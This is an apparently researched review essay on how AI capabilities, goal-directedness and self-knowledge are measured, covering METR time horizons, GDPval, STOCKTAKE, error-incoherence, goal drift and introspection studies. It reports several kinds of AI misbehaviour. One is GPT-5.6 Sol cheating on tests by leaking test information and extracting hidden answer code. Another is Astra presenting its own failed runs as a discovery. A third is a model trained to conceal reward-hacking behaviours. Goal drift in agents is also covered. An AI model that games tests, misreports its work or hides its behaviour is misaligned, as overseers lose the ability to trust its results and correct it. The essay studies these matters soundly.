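The choice of curve matters as well. In March 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR then tried replacing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success. Although this improved the model's results, its estimated horizon fell to nine hours, because the occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve and kept it above 50% for longer. Leaving out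 the tasks that METR had made public reduced the horizon to about seven hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of them.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If every task took half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would halve, but the ratios between horizons, and so the doubling time, would stay the same. The errors would not cancel out this way if METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

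Even a reliable growth rate is hard to interpret, because an hour of human time doesn't always represent the same amount of difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

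### Different horizons for different work

When METR changed its suite of test tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The models had not changed, and METR attributes the differences mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance. The old and new tasks are of a similar kind, so switching to quite different work could change the estimates far more. METR has found similar growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

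Judgement is one of the weak points. For the November update, METR asked models to design tests of AI that its own researchers could use, but its staff didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. But METR doesn't yet have enough tasks of this kind to measure how quickly models are improving at them.

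In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, an author and investor, compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. Faisal gives the real horizons at 80% success as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam calculates that extrapolations from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, or about nine hours and six hours.

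METR didn't measure those longer horizons. Naam's comparison uses estimates made by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into hours. Critics have questioned that conversion and pointed out that employees may give an AI impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible, even a perfect system would never reach 80% success, so it would have no 80% horizon. The ratios of 33 and 41 are therefore too uncertain to use as corrections.

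Still, the direction of the gap is believable, because OpenAI itself says its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. METR's instructions also contain everything a newcomer needs, while ordinary work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

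A model's time horizon also depends on how well the human it is compared with knows the project. METR thinks a two-hour task is best understood as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. If someone who already knew the project could do the same task in 30 minutes, a model with a two-hour horizon would have a 30-minute horizon measured against that person.

### When the model cheats

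In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the tests its work would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

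METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The success rate can depend heavily on how testers treat cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving three honestly, failing two honestly and cheating on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester counts only the honest attempts. Leaving out the cheating also removes half the data. In Sol's case, it left METR with no results for several of its most informative long tasks.

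METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for an employer, who wants software that works rather than code that merely passes a test. But it may underestimate what the model can do, since the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model for finding flaws in a test, which is a real skill but not one METR built the suite to measure. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so more careful wording might change the model's horizon.

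METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Although the time horizon is supposed to make benchmark results easier to interpret, METR relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge how capable Sol was. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

### Tests of paid work

The length of a task is a poor guide to its value. A surgeon's decision may take a minute and matter more than a week of filing. Several tests therefore draw their tasks from work that someone has paid for.

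GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts in each occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model did at least as well as the professional on nearly half the tasks. This measure counts ties in the model's favour, so a score near 50% does not establish equality with professionals. A model that won 35% of comparisons, tied 15% and lost 50% would score 50%, even though experts preferred the professional's work more often.

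EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not report a GDPval score for Astra. A score would have been useful evidence about whether the AGI era had begun, because GDPval is one of the tests closest to the "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter.

The Remote Labor Index tests larger pieces of work, using 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. Judges compare an AI agent's work with the freelancer's. A reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) quotes the index's early results. The best agent successfully completed 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Of the failures, 45.6% were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or had faulty files. These agents date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about Astra. But they show how much the unit of work matters, because models from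 the same year did nearly as well as professionals on GDPval's smaller and more clearly specified tasks.

The most informative results for newer models come from Epoch AI, which tested them on its own staff's work. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues graded models on jobs such as designing graphics and planning research, using the standards they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

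Some of the mistakes were serious. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Fable produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, even though it had received many examples of Epoch's house style. A reviewer who knew the subject could catch both mistakes, but the employer would still have to pay for that person's time. The newer models in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) also fell short of the standard.

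However, the test makes automation look rarer than it is. Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If researchers drop each task once a model can do it, they could truthfully say every year that no model can do the remaining tasks, even as fewer tasks remained.

### Why mathematics is easier than office work

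OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate ordinary computer programs. Most office workers could not solve any of those mathematics problems, but they use such programs every day.

Training explains part of this. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training process rewards those that succeed. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as with a FrontierMath problem or a piece of code. It is harder to apply when success is slow to appear or hard to define, as with a research plan or a chart that readers need to understand.

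A mathematics problem also usually contains everything needed to solve it. An office task might depend on a spreadsheet that someone has moved, or a manager's preference that nobody wrote down, and the worker has to notice that something is missing. In Astra's failed experiment, for example, the results were easy to interpret once someone realised that the output limit was wrong, but nothing in the instructions pointed to the limit.

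Small errors also add up over a long job, as in the example of the hospital's waiting list. A model that gets 98% of single steps right, and can't recover from its mistakes, will finish only 72% of jobs that have 16 steps. The gap between Astra's two scores could therefore appear even if it were equally reliable at each step of both kinds of work. In mathematics, a model can also try several approaches and keep the one that passes a check, but it can't do this with an email to a client, because only the first version it sends counts.

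Progress in one kind of work can therefore leave others almost unchanged. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 on a general index of intelligence, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a buyer who looked only at that index would have seen no improvement. But on an index for coding agents, Astra scored 67, two points above Sol, while using a third as much text.

### Whether work can define "human-level"

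METR's scale measures tasks in human time, but no point on it marks human level. Many people fail at the tasks, but METR calculates a task's length from the times of those who succeeded, which treats people as if they could do every task given enough time. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks are harder than those times suggest.

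Researchers could try to add people to the chart by finding the length of task at which a person succeeds half the time. But the result would depend on how long the person was willing to keep trying. It would also vary by field, since a security expert might have a horizon of months for finding flaws in software and of minutes for drafting a contract. A team would have a longer horizon than any of its members. "Astra has a horizon of a week" is therefore a useful description of Astra, but we can't conclude from it whether Astra has reached human level.

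A natural standard for tests of paid work is whether the employer would accept the result from a person. By that standard, Fable 5.1 has reached human level at making Epoch's basic charts. Epoch has specified the people, the task and the standard of quality. A claim of human level at human cost would also need a price, which time horizons and rubric percentages don't include.

These measures therefore replace "human-level intelligence" with a long list of claims about particular jobs. The list is more useful to employers and economists than the original phrase. But applying the standard in OpenAI's charter requires a single judgment about most economically valuable work, so someone has to combine the claims. Wages are an obvious way to weight them, and better than equal weights, because they reflect what people will pay for each kind of work.

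AI changes the wages this measure depends on. Suppose an economy spends $60 billion a year on programming and $40 billion on nursing, and an AI system learns to do all the programming but none of the nursing. It can do 60% of the work by value, so it meets the charter's standard. Competition then cuts spending on programming to $5 billion a year. The same system then does only 11% of the work by value ($5 billion out of $45 billion) and no longer qualifies as AGI. Using the wages of a fixed year would prevent this, but the choice of year could then decide whether a system qualified.

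## Experiments on how well systems use their abilities toward a goal

Suppose a shop asks an AI agent to order from the cheapest of ten suppliers, and the agent picks one that isn't the cheapest. It may be unable to compare prices reliably, or it may have that ability but have checked only three suppliers. Getting better at comparing prices would help only in the first case. Scores on whole tasks, including time horizons, don't distinguish between these two causes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that keeps failing may lack ability rather than goal-directedness.

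### Comparing a model with its own best performance

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing each model with itself. They test the skills that a task requires one at a time and simulate how well the model would do if it used them fully. They then compare the simulation with what the model actually does:

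$$GD = \frac{R - R_0}{R^* - R_0}$$

- GD is the model's goal-directedness on the task.
- R is the model's average result.
- R₀ is the average result of choosing at random.
- R* is the simulated result if the model made full use of its skills.

A score of 1 means that the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower, and random choices produce a 15 cm tower. Model A could build 17 cm but builds 16.5 cm, so it scores 1.5/2, or 0.75. Model B could build only 16 cm and does, so it scores 1 even though its tower is shorter.

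The real tasks also involved blocks, in a simulated world that the model controlled by typing commands:

| Task | What the model had to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks with an imprecise ruler, then build the tallest tower from two of them | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known heights into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
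| Plan and execute | Do the same, then build the towers despite random slips and distracting text | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task and three to five blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to use slightly less than their full abilities on the two tasks that required measuring.

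The models' most common failure was taking too few measurements. Each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height, or about 1 cm for a 10 cm block, and averaging four readings would halve that error. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got a reading of 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built its towers without doing so. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

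Longer conversations don't explain most of this. When the researchers led Gemini models through the steps one by one in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell short of its simulated best.

The method assumes that a model that has each skill can also work out how to combine them. Otherwise a low score could reflect poor planning, which is a lack of ability. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always identified the right approach, such as measuring before building. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the scores measure something fairly general about each model.

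These scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because those models often made up the simulated world's replies. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that newer models can explore much better. But *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026) found a similar weakness in planning problems. The agents changed things far more often than they inspected them, and they rarely recognised that a goal was impossible.

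### Finding the right choice and making another

A more direct test is to have a model work out the best choice and then check whether the model makes that choice. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used a game with a row of buttons that pay different amounts on average. The player tries to earn as much as possible in 50 presses. A standard method, called UCB, scores each button by adding its average payout so far to a bonus that shrinks the more often the player presses it. Untried buttons come first, because any of them might be the best.

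The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, a medium-sized Google model, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of those cases (64% according to the paper's introduction), it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, even though it had worked out that it should try something new.

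Greater size reduced a different fault, the tendency to copy a button that appeared repeatedly in the record of past presses. The smallest Gemma 2 model did this up to 96% of the time, even when the button gave poor rewards. The 27B model did it only 14% of the time, but still explored too little.

Reasoning seems to narrow the gap between stating and making the right choice, at least for simple decisions. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models could judge that a task needed an outside tool, and whether they then used one. A non-reasoning version of Qwen3 judged correctly but acted wrongly more often than the reverse, by 42.6 percentage points. For the reasoning version, the difference was only 2 points. A small difference does not rule out frequent mistakes, because a model that made each kind of error on 10% of tasks would have a difference of zero, although its judgement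 and action would disagree on a fifth of them.

Increasing a model's size may not be enough to make it use its abilities well. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) examined the internal signals of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. By the final layer, the signal that a tool was needed was almost unrelated to the signal for calling one.

Studies from the second half of 2026 still find the gap. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in a simulated grid where a model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. These cases are illustrations and don't show how often this happens. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) tested agents built on Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and Gemma 4. The agents often abandoned their declared way of planning and reacted to what they had just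 seen. Some of these departures may have been sensible, because the planning methods the models chose did worse than the best fixed method in every comparison.

### Noticing a problem and paying too much to fix it

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. An agent manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six things can go wrong, including a blocked port, a failing supplier and a sudden change in demand, but the agent sees only symptoms, such as longer waits for a berth. Each week it places an order and writes down what it thinks is happening, so the researchers can grade its diagnosis separately from its spending.

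They compare each agent's total cost with two computer policies:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{expert}}}$$

The simple policy tops up the stock to a fixed level every week and ignores the symptoms. The expert policy calculates the probability of each hidden problem from the same weekly data the agent receives. In one run, the simple policy cost $9,101, the expert policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude saved $562 out of a possible $2,169, so it scored 0.26. An agent that costs more than the simple policy gets a negative score.

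In July 2026 four models each played the same 50 scenarios:

| Model | Hidden problems noticed | Average skill | Scenarios cheaper than the simple policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models were almost equally good at detecting problems, usually in the week the problems began, yet two of them did worse on average than a policy with no way of detecting problems. Some errors came from doing too little. Claude correctly diagnosed a blocked port, then ran out of stock and ordered nothing for weeks because it was counting on 104 units in transit, many of them stuck behind the blockage. DeepSeek, by contrast, overreacted to a two-week canal closure. It used air freight, locked in shipping prices for four weeks and ordered 80 extra units,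 when customers were buying about 20 a week and 117 were already on their way.

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the agents' weakness lies in acting rather than in understanding the situation. This is right if understanding means naming the problem, but a manager also needs to judge how long a blockage will last and how much protection is worth buying. The expert policy had the exact probabilities of problems starting and ending, while the agents had only a description in words. Part of the gap between the agents and the expert policy could therefore come from a missing skill rather than a failure to use one. Everitt and colleagues' method could help by testing separately whether each model can work out what a two-week closure is worth.

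### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Another approach is to give a model the same task many times and see whether it fails in the same way. Consistent failures might come from pursuing the wrong goal, while scattered failures suggest that the model isn't steadily pursuing anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

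Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers spread around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and three models each answer it four times:

| | Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
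| Model A | 12, 12, 14, 14 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 6, 6, 16, 16 | 11 | 1 | 25 | 26 | 0.96 |
| Model C | 9, 9, 11, 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Model C is by far the most accurate but has the highest error-incoherence, because the measure ignores how large the error is.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included exams, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Variance made up more of the error on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Within a single question, variance also made up more of the error in a model's longer attempts than in its shorter ones, though both were about equally accurate.

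Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a method that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

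### Objections to the measure

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that the term "incoherence" is misleading, since a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. He adds that increasing model size usually left coherence unchanged or improved it, and that smaller networks' bias came from a lack of ability, which is little evidence of what a capable system would aim for. The last point also applies to exams, where a model that always gives the same wrong answer about chemistry probably has a false belief rather than a different goal.

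One author agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion, and the revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". Another author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, defended the measure. He argued that developers are already reducing the total error, and that the open question is what the remaining failures will look like.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, October 2026) found a more serious problem. On multiple-choice questions, error-incoherence is roughly the share of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the share that are wrong. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine scores 1, because its single error counts entirely as variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once scores 0.125.

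This can make a model look less coherent just because it has improved. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 40 questions out of 100, and gets the other 60 right 80% of the time. 12% of its answers differ from its usual one and 52% are wrong, so it scores 12/52, or 0.23. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer to only five questions, and gets the other 95 right 90% of the time. Its answers vary less (9.5%), but only 14.5% are wrong, so it scores 9.5/14.5, or 0.66.

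Graham and colleagues therefore applied four other measures of consistency to three families of open models, using the hardest fifth of questions in the MMLU exam. On all four, the largest model in each family was more consistent than the smallest. So the claim that larger models become less coherent on hard questions depends heavily on the choice of measure.

They also tested 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, on 175 short questions, such as whether it was fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times. Depending on the model, it took the same position all 20 times on 71% to 94% of the questions. This is good evidence that recent models rarely contradict themselves on clear questions. But the questions required no tools or long series of actions, and most of the models had reasoning turned off, so the results don't show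 how consistent the models are on long tasks.

The finding about long reasoning has withstood criticism better, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more answer options look plausible, whatever model produces it. Hägele and colleagues also found that allowing most models more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence, so unusually long reasoning may partly reflect a model's difficulty with the task.

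*Latent Coherence* (October 2026) tested whether seven leading models' probability estimates were consistent with one another, and found no link between consistency and the length of reasoning. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (October 2026) found that models tended to repeat the same wrong answer, especially models built for reasoning. It looked only at questions where a model's most common answer was wrong, which favours finding repeated mistakes. Still, the difference between reasoning models and others suggests that reasoning can make some errors more consistent.

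### Goal drift over long tasks

An agent can also gradually drift from the goal it started with. Arike and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by giving agents a goal and then exposing them to competing ones. The task records ran to more than 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Every agent drifted more when it had to keep adapting over a long period and when its surroundings pushed it toward another goal.

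For example, an investment agent told to buy only green stocks might drift from that goal by buying oil shares because they are profitable. It might also drift through inaction if its managers briefly told it to maximise profit and then restored the green goal, but it kept the oil shares it had bought in the meantime. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes drift through inaction as more common.

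Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents copied patterns in their own record more as it grew longer. An agent that had bought oil shares 50 times was therefore more likely to keep buying them. The agent may be losing track of its goal, but it might sometimes be reasonably guessing that the managers approved of the earlier purchases.

By March 2026 newer agents resisted direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent models told to maximise a hedge fund's profits mostly did so, even when the simulation pushed them toward other goals. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. This could matter to a company that uses a cheap model for routine work and a better one for the difficult parts. Neither experiment included models from the second half of 2026, so it is unclear whether this weakness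 has shrunk too.

### Inferring effectiveness from skill

Two models with the same skill may still differ greatly in what they achieve with it. In the stock test, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5 were almost equally good at noticing problems, but one saved money on average and the other wasted it. Graham and colleagues also retrained GPT-4.1 on narrow sets of examples, such as insecure code. Most of the retrained versions were still about as good at school arithmetic as the original, but they contradicted themselves more often.

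A model's current ineffectiveness is also a poor guide to how effective it could become. When Schmied and colleagues made Gemma 2 27B try every button once at the start, it did nearly as well as the standard method. The model already knew enough and only needed a better routine. A harness can easily supply such a routine, so a model that knows a lot but acts badly might improve faster than its record suggests.

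Goal-directedness scores also measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish quickly. A model that measures each block once and builds a bad tower as a result might be making poor use of its abilities, or it might be pursuing brevity very effectively.

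## Experiments on whether systems know their own goals

Suppose the model that built a bad tower was actually pursuing brevity. If asked its goal, it would probably have said it was building the tallest tower it could, as assigned. Unless it was lying, it would have been wrong about its own goal.

To detect this kind of error, an experimenter has to know the model's goal without relying on the model's own report. Observing its behavior may not be enough, because different goals can lead to the same choices.

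### A skilled agent that missed the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and collects a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an AI agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In later tests with the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies skilfully, but it tended to run to the end of the level and miss the coin.

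During training, an agent earned the same points for "get the coin" as for "go to the right-hand end", so no one could tell from its record which goal it had learned. Moving the coin made it possible to tell. More varied training largely solved the problem of agents learning the wrong goal. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected them anywhere in the level.

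This agent could only play one game, so its behavior provides little evidence about how often today's language models learn the wrong goal. But it does show that an agent can remain skilled in a new setting while pursuing a different goal from the one it was assigned.

The designers were mistaken in thinking that their rewards singled out the coin. The agent was very good at running to the right, and "error" is an awkward word for what it did because it had no view about its own aim. An agent can be wrong about its own goal only if it can represent that goal, for example by describing it or by predicting what it will do. Language models can do both. A false prediction is the clearest case of error because researchers can check it against behaviour without first settling whether a model has beliefs.

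### Asking about a tendency trained into the model

Researchers can know in advance how a model should describe a tendency of its own if they trained that tendency into it. They usually do this by *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. In one experiment in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of choosing gambles over safe payouts. The examples never described this as risk-taking, but the model later described itself as risk-seeking in conversations that contained none of them.

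Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. With the least fine-tuning they tried, all the risk-taking model's answers showed awareness of its tendency, as did 85% of those from a model trained to write insecure code. In a game where the model tried to make a user say a secret word, the figures were 66% for one word and 56% for another.

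Some of the questions don't require self-knowledge. When asked "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", a model can answer "risk" simply because it favours risk. Its answers about the security of its own code are better evidence. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) also provides better evidence. Models that had become harmful after fine-tuning rated themselves as more harmful, and their ratings moved back after further training corrected the behaviour.

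Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers. They invented choices for 100 characters, each of whom compared two options that differed in five ways. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character picked the option with the higher score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

- w is the character's weight for attribute i, drawn at random between −100 and 100.
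- x is the option's value on that attribute, converted to a common scale.

Suppose only two attributes mattered, and Macbeth's weights were −60 for floor area and 80 for ceiling height. A flat with values of 0.9 and 0.3 would score −30, and one with values of 0.4 and 0.6 would score 24, so he would choose the second.

The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models on 50 choices per character without showing them any weights. They estimated the weights that each model had really learned from a fresh set of choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model to state its weights. The table gives the correlation between the stated weights and the ones the fine-tuned model used:

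| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after practice at accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models couldn't have guessed the answers from common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and the original models' near-zero results confirm this. But at a correlation of 0.54, the stated weights account for only 29% of the variance in the real ones.

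This is the best evidence that models can describe what drives their choices in some detail. However, the weights belonged to characters the models were playing. The experiment therefore shows that a model can know a rule it follows on request, which may differ from knowing its own goals. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspected at all, since learning to make the choices might also have taught them the matching descriptions.

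Fine-tuning doesn't always have this side effect. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a small Llama model to write recipes without five common ingredients, including garlic and butter. After training, it left out all five for about 90% of dishes, up from 4%. But when Agarwal asked which of a chef's usual ingredients it would avoid, it named only 0.16 of the five on average, down from 0.48 before training. It had also become less likely to mention these ingredients, even when describing what a professional chef would use.

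The same model was much better at predicting its choices one by one. What it said it would put in a dish matched its later recipes for 87.8% of the ingredients. Someone who knew only how often it avoided each ingredient would have been right 77.4% of the time. The model may have predicted its choices by, in effect, starting to write the recipe, which would let it foresee a choice without being able to state the rule behind it.

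A system that gives a false or incomplete account of its goals may be lying rather than ignorant. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) questioned a model with 52 known behaviours that exploited flaws in an automatic scoring system. Its trainers had taught it to conceal these behaviours, and it reported only two. The researchers then attached an add-on that they had trained, on other models, to describe implanted behaviours. With the add-on, the model reported 16, but it never mentioned the goal that connected the behaviours, which was to score highly. The original model's failure to report a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it didn't know about it. Its failure to mention the goal even with the add-on more strongly suggests ignorance, although the add-on had been trained to describe only one behaviour per model.

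### Predicting ordinary behaviour

Models might know about a tendency that someone has just trained into them but not about the ones they ordinarily have. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 models on nine sets of tasks, covering behaviors such as lying under pressure, demographic bias and giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer. They measured how often each model showed each behavior under different conditions, such as different exam subjects, and compared these rates with predictions.

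Their most important control was to take the model itself out of the question. If a model predicts its own behaviour no better than it would by describing AI in general, the prediction isn't evidence of self-knowledge. The last column covers only the tests of ability, where the models predicted their success on exam questions:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation, all nine sets | Correlation, success on exams |
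|---|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model, shown the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model, shown the questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Exam subjects that are hard for one model are mostly hard for the others, so each model had little to predict that was specific to itself. They differed much more in how they handled customer-service rules and questions involving demographic groups. Self-knowledge would have been more useful there, but their predictions about themselves were no more accurate.

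The models' predictions about themselves were also too favorable. On tasks where a high rate was harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. One Llama model predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure in any exam subject.

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and the other leading model in the study were not measurably better at describing themselves than smaller models, although they may have been slightly better. Where they did improve, it was at predicting AI assistants in general. A system can therefore know far more about the world than a smaller one without knowing noticeably more about itself. OpenAI reports that Astra makes misleading claims about its own capabilities about a third as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model that knows its capabilities may still not know its inclinations.

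Training can make models a little better at describing their own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. But when Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they used to behave. The improvement also didn't extend to other kinds of task.

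### Injected "thoughts"

Anthropic has tried a more direct approach by changing a model's internal state and testing whether the model detects the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the numerical activity inside a model as it read a request to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern representing bread. Lindsey added such patterns to the model's activity while asking it whether it detected an injected thought.

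A trial counted as a success only if the model noticed the injection and named the right concept. It also had to report the injection before using the word for that concept, so it couldn't work out the answer by reading its own output. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

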